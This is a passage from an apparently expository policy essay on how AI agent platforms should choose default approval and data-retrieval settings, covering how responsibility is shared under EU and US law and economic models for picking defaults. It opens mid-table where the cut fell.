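| The default was act-first and nobody changed it | The platform and the company | The platform | Both |
| The default was ask-first and the maker loosened it | The company | The maker | The company |
| The administrator fixed act-first for every agent | The company | The administrator | The company |
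| The platform moved existing agents from ask-first to act-first | The platform, and the company if it had clear notice | The platform | Mostly the platform |

When the maker keeps the default, her share of the responsibility should depend on what the builder showed her. If the last screen before publishing showed that the agent would send emails without asking, publishing it was close to choosing that setting. If the setting was on a page she had no reason to open, more of the responsibility lies with the platform.

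When a maker loosens the setting, her employer takes on most of the responsibility, because the company benefits from the agent and decides how much time she has to check it. OpenAI tells makers to take care with approvals in any workflow that can send, edit, post or delete. How the platform offered the change still matters. If she clicked "don't ask again" on a reminder to one colleague, and the software applied that to every email the agent would ever send, she agreed to a much smaller change than the software made. UpGuard found that Claude Code's suggested rules could be too broad in this way.

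When the IT manager has fixed the setting, the head of support can't be blamed for failing to change it. But she still connected a customer list to an agent that she may have known would never ask for approval. Suppose instead that the IT manager had fixed the setting to ask-first and the evening colleague had approved the email. His approval wouldn't settle who is accountable either. If the prompt showed the mailing list's name but not its 300 outside recipients, he didn't agree to email them.

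The case against the platform is clearest when the platform changes the setting after deployment. The head of support may have checked in the spring that her agent asked first and relied on that ever since. Kochar and colleagues built a demonstration of a similar problem. In it, a user lets an assistant read files and search the web, and six months later an update adds a tool for sending email. Without a safeguard, the assistant can use the new tool at once, as if the old consent covered it. Their safeguard checks each tool call against a dated record of what the user agreed to, and keeps new kinds of tools off until the user approves them.

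A platform can have good reasons to change a default. Judging by Anthropic's own test comparing people with its reviewing model, moving Claude Code users to auto mode may well have prevented more harm than it caused. But the platform still owes users notice so that they can take other precautions.

Some of the responsibility can also return to the customer. OpenAI advises administrators to decide in advance whether new actions in a connected app should switch on automatically or wait for review. An administrator who chooses automatic activation accepts at least some later changes without seeing them.

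### What platforms assign to their customers

Some companies use their contracts to pass responsibility to their customers. Since 4 November 2026, xAI's Grok Bot has been able to make phone calls for its users in the United States. According to Digitalisierung & Recht's *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, a post on a German law blog, the terms of use name the user as the "caller of record" and make the user solely responsible. The agent must introduce itself as a virtual assistant acting for the user. The French trade publication ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses from an AI agent.

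OpenAI's documentation for workspace agents lists duties for a company's administrators but doesn't assign blame. Before the company widely releases agents that can change outside systems, administrators are supposed to define how staff will review and approve changes, undo mistakes and respond to incidents. If administrators let makers publish agents that use the makers' own accounts, OpenAI tells them to allow this only for people who understand the risk, limit who can use the agents, avoid sensitive apps and audit the configurations regularly.

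Most of these tasks belong with the customer, who knows its own staff and data. But the coffee company may not have anyone who can write an incident plan. OpenAI's ask-first default for write actions matters more to a company like that, because it applies even if nobody has read the advice. A contract that makes the user solely responsible also applies whether the user picked a setting or never saw it. The contract can settle which of its two signers pays, but not who should have prevented the harm, and the person who answers Grok Bot's call isn't a party to it.

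### European data protection law

In the European Union, the leaked spreadsheet falls mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016). Article 25(2) requires that, by default, an organisation processes only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data the organisation collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can access them. By default, the organisation also may not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the individual acts to allow it.

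This duty binds the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For the support agent, the controller is the coffee company. The platform will usually be a "processor", which handles data on the controller's behalf. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2019) confirm that the article doesn't directly address processors or software producers. Recital 78, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, says only that producers "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account.

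Morgan Lewis' *The eData Guide to GDPR* recounts that European regulators' advisory group had recommended making the principles binding on the designers and producers of technology too, but the law puts the Article 25(2) duty on the company that kept a default, and the platform that chose it usually has none. Controllers can pressure platforms by refusing to buy products with careless defaults. Recital 78 mentions public purchasing as one way to do this, but a small coffee company has much less bargaining power than a government.

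Article 25(2) of the GDPR applies more clearly to retrieval scope than to approval settings. If the support agent searches the whole drive by default, it processes the former customer's angry letter without needing it, which comes close to what the article forbids. The article doesn't require an agent to ask before sending an email. The GDPR's separate security rules may require some check, but they don't prescribe a permission prompt.

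Accountability is less clear when a platform changes a setting on its own initiative. The GDPR treats a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing as a controller for that processing. It also lets people claim compensation from a processor that acted outside the controller's instructions. A platform that widens what existing agents can read looks closer to these cases than one that ships a broad default from the start, though the platform would probably reply that its contract allows updates. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation when White & Case wrote *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* in 2026.

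### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's human oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. An ordinary support agent is very unlikely to count. The rules don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain all the articles discussed here.

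The Act divides duties between the "provider", who develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the "deployer", who uses it at work. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on machines. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

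The Act therefore doesn't require ask-first as the default. A provider could apparently ship a recruitment agent with act-first as the default and tell employers to turn approvals on, if this was adequate for the risk. Article 26 would then require the employer to follow those instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. An employer who kept the default could be breaking the law.

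A prompt that people approve by reflex would be a poor way to meet Article 14, but the Act sets no minimum share of mistakes that reviewers must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe an asymmetric division of responsibility for over-reliance between providers and deployers, and discuss how hard it will be to enforce a duty to make people aware of over-reliance.

For agent builders, the more important provision is Article 25 of the AI Act (not Article 25 of the GDPR). Say a personnel manager uses a general agent builder to make an agent that ranks job applicants. Her company becomes the system's provider, with a provider's duties, because she gave the system a high-risk purpose. The platform is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still give the company documentation, explain known failures and provide access for testing.

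That duty to help doesn't apply if the platform has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the documentation might therefore be enough to remove the duty, even if the builder makes it easy to create a recruitment agent. But the same article also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies the AI system or tools inside it. The article doesn't specify how that requirement applies to a platform that has ruled out high-risk use.

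The roles are also hard to apply to agents. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre, notes that the intended purpose and risk class of agentic systems can be hard to discern. Digitalisierung & Recht points out that the Act has no separate concept of an agent. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) sorts the companies involved into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A maker who describes a job in a few sentences and connects a mailbox is partly an integrator and partly a deployer.

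### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It now treats software as a product, including software that customers access only over the internet. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter use after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. Each country must write it into its own law, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported five days before the deadline that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

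The directive doesn't help the people on the spreadsheet. It compensates for death and injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. An invasion of privacy or a purely financial loss is not enough. ActuIA likewise concludes that businesses selling agents under their own brand are liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

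The directive could help the customer if she got an electric shock after the support agent told her to keep using a leaking coffee machine. But information isn't a product under the directive, so a court would have to decide whether a wrong answer is a defect in the software that produced it. If it is, the directive rules out several defences platforms might raise. Courts must consider foreseeable use of a product, including lapses of concentration. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person, and that liability doesn't shrink because somebody else, such as the maker, also contributed to the harm.

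It is unclear who counts as the manufacturer of the finished agent. The directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and anyone who puts their name on one. If the coffee company "developed" its support agent by describing it to a builder, the platform may be the manufacturer of a component. The platform could then escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished agent. That defence is plausible if the head of support loosened a setting, but much less plausible if she kept the platform's default.

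Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control also becomes a manufacturer. Changing a setting with a switch the platform provides probably doesn't count as such a modification, because the platform has consented to the change and could have considered it in its risk assessment.

The directive is stricter about changes by the platform itself. Software stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, and the manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that its own update introduced the defect later. A platform that loosens a default therefore can't rely on the product having been safe at launch. Builders released before the deadline generally stay under the older rules, but an update that substantially modifies them brings them under the new ones. Whether a switch from ask-first to act-first counts as substantial may depend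 on whether the platform anticipated it in its original risk assessment. Tightening a default is legally safer, since under the directive an improved version doesn't by itself prove the old one defective.

Once an injured person's claim is plausible, a court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Those documents might include figures on how many makers ever changed a setting.

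A separate AI Liability Directive would have dealt with more of these gaps, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed what the withdrawal left open, including how to assign responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back, in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Until they agree, contracts and national law will mostly govern financial losses.

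### American law and two cases about shipped settings

The United States has no general federal law on defaults, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Applying this test involves two questions from the argument about platforms, namely whether people could have changed the setting and whether a safer one would have sacrificed too much. The coffee company's customers could hardly have avoided the leak, but a platform might persuade the FTC that the benefits of the act-first default outweigh the harm.

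Bygrave's *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017) notes that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long promoted privacy in product design through settlements with companies. Two of its cases were based partly on the settings companies shipped, though neither involved an AI agent. In one, from 2011, the FTC alleged that an Android app from FrostWire, a maker of file-sharing software, was set to share users' photos, videos and documents publicly as soon as they installed it. FrostWire agreed to stop using such defaults.

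In 2022, the FTC accused Epic Games of harming children and teenagers by turning on live voice and text chat by default in Fortnite, a game that matched them with strangers. Epic later added a way to turn off voice chat, but the FTC said it was hard to find. Epic settled, agreeing to pay $275 million over alleged violations of children's privacy law and to leave chat off for young players unless they or their parents turned it on. Because of the settlement, no judge decided whether the defaults were unlawful. The case suggests that the FTC won't accept an off switch as a complete defence, at least when the people affected are children.

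It is less certain how the agency would treat an agent builder. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, takes remarks by the FTC's chair to mean that whoever gives an agent an instruction is liable for the result. Hennis writes for a training company, and a chair's remarks aren't law. The principle would also be hard to apply to defaults. The head of support told the agent to send a spreadsheet to the repair firm, but nobody told it to send without asking. Responsibility moves towards the platform if the default counts as the platform's instruction, but stays with her company if only her own words count.

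People harmed by an agent can't sue under the FTC Act themselves, so they depend mostly on state law. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law could apply to both the platform and the coffee company. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was also at fault. So the platform could point out that the company was free to change the setting, and the company could reply that the platform had chosen it.

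## How a default should be chosen

A platform that shares responsibility for its defaults needs a standard for choosing them. The law sets a few minimums, such as the GDPR's rule on personal data, but leaves most settings open. Researchers and lawyers have proposed several standards, which can lead to different settings for the same support agent.

### Five standards and their weak points

A default applies when someone hasn't made a choice, so a platform could use the setting that most makers would choose if they understood the options. If most well-informed makers would let an agent confirm orders without asking, a default that makes it ask first only gives them extra work. But makers may prefer to let the agent act because any harm falls on their customers. The majority's choice can also be wrong for a minority with much more to lose, such as a clinic that emails test results.

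Nobody can observe informed choices directly, but a platform can count how many people change a setting. Thaler and Sunstein therefore suggested choosing the default that the fewest people change, a rule of thumb that Goldin and Reck discuss in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (2020). When few people change a default, few have to spend time doing so, and most presumably have something close to what they want. But people may also keep a default because nothing drew their attention to it, as often happens with a broad retrieval scope. A platform that follows this rule will therefore tend to pick the settings whose drawbacks its customers notice least.

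A third option is to choose the default with the least expected harm, counting harm to third parties and the burden of answering prompts. This standard gives direct weight to the customer with the cracked tank, but someone has to estimate the harms. A platform can time how long people take to answer a prompt, but it seldom learns of the harm a bad email causes, so its estimate could easily omit most of that harm. The estimate also has to include the harm from what a cautious agent fails to do, such as finding the engineers' notice about leaking tanks.

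A penalty default is a setting that people dislike so much that almost everyone changes it. Ayres and Gertner introduced the idea in 1989 as a way to make the better-informed party reveal something. Goldin and Reck imagine a law that takes the whole estate of anyone who dies without a will, which would give people a strong reason to write one. In an agent builder, a new agent might be unable to email anyone outside the company until its maker, say the head of support, states whom it will write to and why. She knows this and the platform doesn't, so her answer would help the platform suggest a suitable approval rule. The objection is that some people will keep the default, and they or others will suffer the penalty. The heirs of someone who never wrote a will would get nothing, and a maker who overlooks the block would leave customers without replies. The platform also learns nothing if the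 maker can remove the block with one careless click.

With active choice there is no default, and the maker has to pick a setting before publishing the agent. The platform steers makers less, though its wording can still influence them, as happened with the cookie notices. Every maker has to spend time on the question, including those who would have been happy with any sensible default. A maker who doesn't know what a write action is may pick any option just to get past the screen.

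### When a forced choice beats a default

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied a large American financial company that had used active choice by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to hand in a form to indicate whether they wanted to join the pension plan. The company then moved to a telephone system that left new employees out of the plan unless they called.

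Employees who had received the form had an enrolment rate 28 percentage points higher three months after joining the company. Later employees took up to 30 months to reach similar savings rates. The form therefore seems to have brought decisions forward more than it changed them. The move from paper to telephone may also have had some effect, which can't be separated from the form's in the data.

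Only about 5% of employees failed to return the form, although the company didn't punish them. Carroll and colleagues think it helped that the form came in a packet with legally required forms. The company treated a missing form as a refusal, so even this system had an unadvertised default. An agent builder can avoid such a default by blocking publication of an agent until its maker has chosen.

A reminder alone may achieve much less. At another company, researchers sent a survey about retirement saving to 1,503 employees who hadn't joined the pension plan. Of the 123 who answered, only four (3.3%) joined within four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't answer. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that thinking about the plan was enough to make people join. Permission prompts may be more effective because they recur.

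Carroll and colleagues also built a model of when a well-meaning planner should force a choice. Each person has a best setting *b* but starts at the default *a*. In every period spent at the wrong setting, the person loses

*L* = *κ*(*b* − *a*)²

where *κ* is a constant that turns distance into cost. Changing the setting takes effort, and the amount varies, so waiting for a quiet week can make sense. But people also give too much weight to today's effort and put the change off for too long. Let *q* be the chance that someone changes the setting in a given period, and *k* the average effort when they do. Rearranging the model's equation gives a total expected loss of

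*k* + *L* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

Take a maker who loses $2 a week from a poor setting, would need $10 worth of effort to change it, and has a 5% chance of doing so each week. On average she waits 19 weeks, so she loses $38 from the setting plus the $10 of effort, or $48 in total. Another maker loses $40 a week, so he changes the setting immediately and loses only the $10. The maker with the smaller problem ends up worse off because it doesn't annoy her enough to fix it right away. A forced choice would have cost her about $10, or a little more if it came in a busy week.

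In the model, the best policy depends on how much people procrastinate and how much their wishes differ. If they procrastinate little and want similar things, the planner should put the default in the middle. If they procrastinate little but want very different things, a default near one end can be better, because the people it suits badly opt out at once and the rest are already close to what they want. A good default therefore sometimes leads many people to opt out, contrary to the rule of thumb that opt-outs should be kept low. If people procrastinate a lot, active choice is best even when their wishes differ only a little.

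Some settings offer only two options, such as whether an agent acts first or asks first, but others allow a range. For example, a maker could let the agent offer refunds without approval up to some limit, and the platform has to decide whether the default limit is zero, $50 or $500.

In the model, people know better than the planner what suits them. Carroll and colleagues think this is true of how much to save but often false of which funds to buy, so they suggest making employees choose a savings rate while keeping a default fund. An agent builder could divide its settings the same way. The head of support knows whether refunds need a second look, so the builder can ask her. She probably can't judge the file permissions on a shared drive, so that setting needs a good default.

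### When nobody changes the setting

If nobody changes a default, the reason may be that changing it is hard work, or that nobody thought about it. Goldin and Reck show how much depends on which it is. In their model, people behave as if leaving the default cost an amount *γ*, so they leave only when

gain from the best setting > *γ*

Only a share *π* of this "as-if cost" is a real burden, such as time spent reading. The rest reflects inattention or habit, and a person who overcomes it loses nothing. Compared with a default, active choice changes each person's welfare by

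gain from the best setting − *πγ*

The sum covers only people who would otherwise have kept the default, because those who would have changed it anyway face the same burden under both policies.

In a hypothetical group of 100 makers, 60 prefer act-first, which is worth $50 a year more to each of them than ask-first. The other 40 prefer ask-first, by $200 a year each. All of them behave as if changing the setting cost $250, so nobody changes it, whatever the default. The table shows the total yearly loss in dollars, compared with everyone having the right setting at no cost.

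| Policy | Choosing really costs $5 | Choosing really costs $50 | Choosing costs $5, and each act-first agent does $60 more harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act-first default | 8,000 | 8,000 | 14,000 |
| Ask-first default | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Active choice | 500 | 5,000 | 4,100 |

The majority's preferred default does worst in every column, because the minority has more to lose. Active choice beats the ask-first default only if the real cost of choosing is less than $30 per maker. At the wage in the earlier email example, $5 pays for ten minutes, perhaps enough to understand an approval setting, while $50 pays for an hour and 40 minutes, which someone might need to check who can open the files on a drive. The platform would see the same behaviour in both cases, since nobody leaves either default. If harm to third parties is counted, ask-first is best even when choosing is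 cheap, as long as each act-first agent does more than about $42 of extra harm.

Goldin and Reck prove a general version of this result. Forcing a choice is the best available policy if the real share of the cost is low enough, and the worst if it is high enough. In the pension plan they analysed, the dividing line was 8% of the as-if cost, or about $160 for the median employee. Above that line, the best policy was the default that the fewest people opted out of. The case for forcing a choice is even weaker if people choose badly when forced.

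They also give conditions under which it is right to choose the default that the fewest people will change. The burden of changing it must be mostly real, people's preferences must cluster evenly around one setting, and the burden must be unrelated to what people want. The last condition looks doubtful for agent builders, because a small clinic may need ask-first more than a software company does and have less time to find the setting.

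A platform can learn more about what people want by assigning defaults at random. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give the example of an internet company that wants to use its customers' data. Suppose 40% agree when they have to opt in, and 65% stay in when they have to opt out. If making an option the default never puts anyone off choosing it, 40% would agree either way, 35% would refuse either way, and 25% go along with the default. Of the 75% who choose consistently, 53% (40/75) prefer to agree. The other 25% could want either option, so the share of all customers who prefer to agree lies between 40% and 65%.

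The same arithmetic works for approval settings. In the hypothetical trial where 50% of makers left ask-first and 20% left act-first, 70% chose consistently, and 71% of those preferred act-first. The method assumes that consistent choices reflect real preferences, which fails if people misunderstand the options in the same way under both defaults. Some of those who left ask-first may have wanted fewer prompts rather than unsupervised emails. The calculation also leaves out the customers who receive the emails.

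### Sorting actions for approval

A platform can avoid many of these conflicts by giving different tool calls different defaults. The default should depend mainly on whether someone can undo the action, whether it reaches anyone outside the organisation, and whether it involves sensitive information. Yan sorted 120 tools similarly, by type of action, data sensitivity and outside effects, and three people who labelled the tools independently mostly agreed.

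| Tool call | Can someone undo it? | Does it reach outsiders? | Is it sensitive? | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a reply | Yes | No | Rarely | Act-first |
| Confirming an order | No | Yes | Slightly | Act-first or model review |
| Offering a refund | Hardly | Yes | Somewhat | The maker chooses a limit |
| Deleting old letters for good | No | No | Often | Ask-first |
| Sending a customer list to another firm | No | Yes | Very | Blocked until someone approves the recipient |

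Under nearly every standard, the default for the draft should be act-first. Most makers would want it, few would switch away from it, and a bad draft does no harm until someone sends it. The standards also lead to mostly the same answer for the customer list, which few informed makers would want an agent to send unsupervised.

The default for refunds is harder to choose. Makers who tire of prompts will leave ask-first, so a rule that minimises departures from the default favours act-first, while counting the harm may favour ask-first. Companies also have different refund policies, which their heads of support know, so active choice suits this setting well. The options can include a spending limit, so that the agent asks only about larger refunds.

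An ordinary prompt may not protect the customer list enough, because people approve so much of what they see. A block that the IT manager can lift for one named recipient is a mild penalty default. It makes someone at the company state where the data should go, which would probably have exposed the mix-up between the two mailing lists.

Software can do some of the sorting, but not reliably. On 100 tools it hadn't seen before, Yan's classifier matched the human labels 90% of the time for the main type of action and 77.8% for data sensitivity. Yan's program sensibly prompts the user when the classifier is unsure, but this doesn't catch mistakes the classifier makes with confidence.

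Kochar and colleagues also propose sorting actions by sensitivity, size of consequences and reversibility, but they want the user to decide what the agent may do in each group. Under their proposal, the agent must ask when the user has expressed no preference, and it must not act if nobody is there to answer. They say Claude Code's model review falls short because a classifier approves actions instead of the user.

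That judgement seems at odds with Anthropic's experiment, in which the reviewing model caught far more dangerous commands than people did. The disagreement is partly about what approval is for. If it exists to prevent harm, the catch rate should determine who approves. Kochar and colleagues value personal autonomy, so they think a decision can belong to the user even if a model would decide better. Their argument is strong for an agent that handles the user's own messages and money, but weaker for the support agent, because the evening colleague's click doesn't protect the autonomy of the customers whose details he sends.

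### Choosing a retrieval scope

The same properties apply to reading, though they work differently. Nobody can undo a disclosure, so reversibility is little help once private information has appeared in an answer. The useful questions are who will see the answers, how sensitive the files are, and what goes wrong if a document is missing.

The standards conflict more here than they do over approvals. Few people change a broad scope, because they don't notice it, so minimising departures from the default favours access to the whole drive. If makers knew about the angry letters on the drive, many would probably choose something narrower. Which default does less harm depends on the files and, as with the staff-policy agent, on how much harm a missed answer does.

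Kochar and colleagues propose tying data minimisation to the user's task. Under this rule, the support agent would get manuals, warranty terms and current product notices, but not old correspondence. This is better than a rule of "as few files as possible", because the engineers' notice about leaking tanks is clearly relevant to the task.

Active choice can solve part of the scope problem. A builder could start with no folders connected and have the head of support pick them, which also makes her say what the agent is for. She can't pick a folder she has never heard of, so before publishing the agent, the builder could run some recent customer questions against the chosen folders and list the ones it couldn't answer. The platform should still set a default for matters she can't easily judge, such as leaving out files somebody shared with the whole company by accident.

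### What people say they want from agents

Surveys and experiments offer some evidence about informed choices, though their participants are not always well informed. In a study by Wu and colleagues, 205 people trained an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share with various tools. They gave a lasting "yes" to 33.8% of requests and a lasting "no" to 10.7%. The rest of their answers, more than half, applied only to that occasion. Similarly, Yan's participants mostly set their standing rules to "ask".

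The answers varied with the subject. Participants gave a lasting "yes" to 55.6% of requests about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. Within travel, the share was 43.9% for a calendar but 17.8% for online file storage, where the assistant would find things like passport scans. A single setting for "travel" would therefore be too coarse.

People disagreed most about account credentials and employment details, and least about the music they listened to. By Carroll and colleagues' reasoning, an ordinary default should be adequate for music, while active choice is more likely to be worth the effort for credentials.

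Participants were also easily mistaken about what a task required. When they wrongly believed a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share that data about 78% of the time. A platform that copied their answers would copy these mistakes too.

The software practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues had firmer limits. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other requests. Yet 61.7% would never let an agent have sensitive data, and 58.9% would never let it have email or other personal information, so they evidently didn't regard all reading as harmless. The email figure doesn't directly apply to a support agent, whose job is to answer email.

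Respondents also cared about reversibility and scope. Of them, 69.2% were less willing to allow deletion, and 81.3% were more willing to grant access with clear limits. One interviewee relied on backups to recover from mistakes, and Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether the user can undo the action. More than half of the respondents wanted a permanent record of what the agent did, and a similar share wanted finer controls.

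An experiment gives some support to having agents ask selectively. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had 450 Americans use an agent that wrote for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Participants first supplied real personal information, including things they didn't want the others to know. The agent asked before every message, never asked, or asked only when another model detected something potentially sensitive.

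People whose agent asked them to approve only selected messages reported less concern about privacy and more trust than people who approved every message. They also felt more in control and were better at identifying messages that leaked private information. Concern and trust were similar whether the agent always asked or never asked, so participants don't seem to have valued approval for its own sake.

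This study was one short session with a small, older model, and Yan's experiment showed that people can feel in control without being protected. The better detection of leaks is more useful evidence, but it differs from Yan's result, where people who saw fewer prompts did no better. The prompts in Zhang and colleagues' study concerned the participants' own secrets, which they could recognise at a glance, an advantage the evening colleague lacks when checking an email about somebody else's refund.

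### Defaults fitted to the person or the task

If people want different things, a platform could predict what each person wants. Wu and colleagues trained a system on participants' earlier decisions and those of similar people. It correctly predicted 85.1% of decisions overall, and 94.4% of the quarter where its confidence was highest.

With no earlier decisions from the person, predictions were only 66.9% accurate. About 69% of the decisions in the test data were grants, so sharing everything would have been right slightly more often, though it would have overridden every refusal. One to four earlier queries raised accuracy by 10.8 points. Prediction is therefore weakest for new users, who depend most on the default.

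Even with the full history, the system granted about 15% of the requests that people had refused, or roughly 350 of 2,319. The test also left out every "ask me next time" answer, which are probably the hardest cases. Predictions were much worse for people whose decisions varied from one subject to another, and were right 49% of the time for one such person.

Fitted defaults are also harder to see. Two colleagues could run the same agent and find that it asks one of them and not the other, with nothing on the settings page to explain why. A researcher or an administrator can examine a published default, but would have to test predicted defaults person by person. To protect personal data, the system also needed more of it: participants' age, education, gender and attitudes to privacy.

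Learning from clicks also risks mistaking reflexive approvals for preferences, as Salerno and colleagues warned. Kochar and colleagues rule out this kind of delegation, since their scheme doesn't let an agent express preferences on the user's behalf. Wu and colleagues would let users decide whether to accept the predictions, and suggest leaving out the kinds of data people disagree about most.

Fitting the default to the task avoids much of this. A platform can publish a rule that anyone can check, such as "agents that write to customers start with a refund limit of zero". Carroll and colleagues' results still apply within each group, so if the makers in a group want different things, the platform may need to have them choose for themselves. The rule will suit some makers less well than a good prediction of their preferences would, but they can see the setting and change it.

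A platform could also use predictions only to add checks, never to remove them. A mistaken prediction would then cause an unnecessary prompt rather than the disclosure of a file. This would work only if the extra prompts were rare, because too many would make people stop using the setting.

### How to introduce or change a default

A platform with a good standard can still choose a bad default if nobody outside the platform can see how it applied the standard. The easiest remedy is to publish each default with the reason for it, though platforms often don't document even the default. A useful reason would include whose interests the platform considered and what it estimated, such as how often agents pick a wrong recipient.

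The reason matters because people learn from defaults. In laboratory experiments, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2022) found that defaults carried more information when the person setting them and the person choosing had similar interests. Participants were also more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice. So if a platform ships one setting but recommends another in its documentation, fewer people will follow the recommendation than if it were the default.

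Before changing a default, a platform should test the new one on a random sample. About 300 makers in each group would usually be enough to tell whether 20% or 30% of them leave a setting. Harm is rarer, so detecting a change in it takes more data. Detecting a fall from one harmful email in 500 to one in 1,000 would take about 23,500 emails per group, and more if emails from the same agent resemble each other. At 20 emails a day, 300 agents would send that many in four days. Having people judge all 47,000 emails, at 30 seconds each, would cost about $12,000, which is trivial for a large platform but a real expense for a small one.

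Giving notice and respecting earlier choices are harder to get right. Anthropic's change to Claude Code also switched people who liked the old default but had never saved it. A platform can avoid this by having makers confirm an important setting once, even if they leave it unchanged. The head of support's "keep asking" would then count as a choice that a later update has to respect.

When a platform loosens a default, existing agents should generally keep the old setting until their makers agree to the new one, because people have relied on the old setting and third parties get no notice of the change. A tightened default should usually apply to existing agents too, because it protects people who can't consent. But it may break work that depends on the old setting, so makers need a warning and a temporary way to restore it. If a platform leaves every old agent alone, an unsafe setting can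 survive for years, as GitHub's change showed.

After changing a default, the platform should report how many people switched away from it, in which direction, how soon, and whether a prompt had offered them the switch. The share who stayed means little without these details. Platforms already collect most of this information, though they may not want competitors to have it.

A full procedure takes weeks, and some changes can't wait. If attackers are using an open setting to steal data, the platform should close it first and explain afterwards. Small changes, such as letting an agent rename its own drafts, don't justify a trial. The effort should grow with the number of agents affected and the irreversible harm the change could cause.

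The platform's own interest is the harder problem. A company that earns more when agents run without pausing can choose the default that suits it and justify it later. Announcing in advance which results would stop a change makes this harder, as does letting an outside group judge a sample of the emails. But a platform that asks more questions may lose customers to one that asks fewer, so voluntary procedures will tend to be weakest where commercial pressure is strongest. Large customers can require these procedures in their contracts. The coffee company doesn't have that power, but it would benefit if a platform then applied the same rules to everyone.
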